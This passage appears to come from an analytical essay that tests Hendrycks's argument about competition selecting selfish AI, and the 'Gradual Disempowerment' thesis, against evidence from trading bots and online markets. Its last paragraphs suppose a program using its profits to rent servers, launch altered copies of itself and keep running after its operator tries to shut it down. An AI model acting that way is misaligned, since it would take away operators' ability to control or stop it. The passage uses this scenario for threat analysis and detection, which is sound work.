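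Even if most people saw the problem, competition might make it hard to stop. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi gives the rise of agriculture as an example of a change that competitive pressure brought about without anyone choosing it. He considers three conditions that could in principle prevent such a future: a world government, strong cooperation between countries, or a defensive advantage large enough for a country to stay safe without keeping up with its rivals.

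*Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't depend on AI systems having selfish motives, which is the most disputed part of Hendrycks's argument. But its argument holds only if AI replaces people in nearly everything that gives them influence. If governments still needed human soldiers, or companies still needed human engineers, those people could bargain on behalf of everyone else.

### What online markets tell us about each step

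The markets in the earlier sections provide some evidence for the first three steps of Hendrycks's argument and almost none for the fourth.

| Claim | Evidence from online markets | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Successful systems get copied | Some Polymarket bots make large profits, while most lose money | Proof that copies of successful programs also succeed |
| Competition forces delegation | Programs have replaced nearly all human traders on stock exchanges | Evidence about broad decisions, such as running a company |
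| Selection favours selfish traits | Accuracy collapsed in one simulated market, and false claims rose in most of El and Zou's tests | Any sign that programs evolved to resist their operators |
| AI systems escape human control | None | Programs that reproduce without human approval |
| Institutions stop needing people | Stock exchanges earn fees whether people or programs trade | Evidence about governments and whole economies |

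A trader's past profits on Polymarket are a poor predictor of later ones, so the evidence on copying is weaker than it looks. If profitable traders don't stay profitable, selection can't do much to improve the next generation.

Competition doesn't always favour delegation either. In the laboratory markets in Wuhan, fast programs earned far less than people when they filled one side of the market, and an owner would have done better to use a person. Where competition did favour delegation, as on stock exchanges, the programs took over a narrow task, and their owners still decide how much money to give them.

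Platforms also differ in how much they need people. Digg closed partly because it could no longer trust that its votes came from people, and streaming services need listeners who pay for subscriptions. Such businesses lose money if programs drive people away, so they have a reason to protect their human users. A stock exchange has much less reason to care who is trading, which makes it a better small-scale example of what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

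The fourth step depends mainly on who controls copying. Winning in the market does not give a trading program control over whether it is copied. The profit goes into its operator's account, and the operator decides whether to launch another copy, change the code or spend the money on something else. If a regulator froze the account or the operator lost interest, the program would stop, however profitable it had been.

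That would change if a program could use its profits to rent servers, launch altered copies of itself and keep running after its operator tried to shut it down. Investigators could see part of this in Polymarket's ledger, which records transfers between wallets. The ledger doesn't show whether a person approved a transfer, so they would also need records from the server companies.
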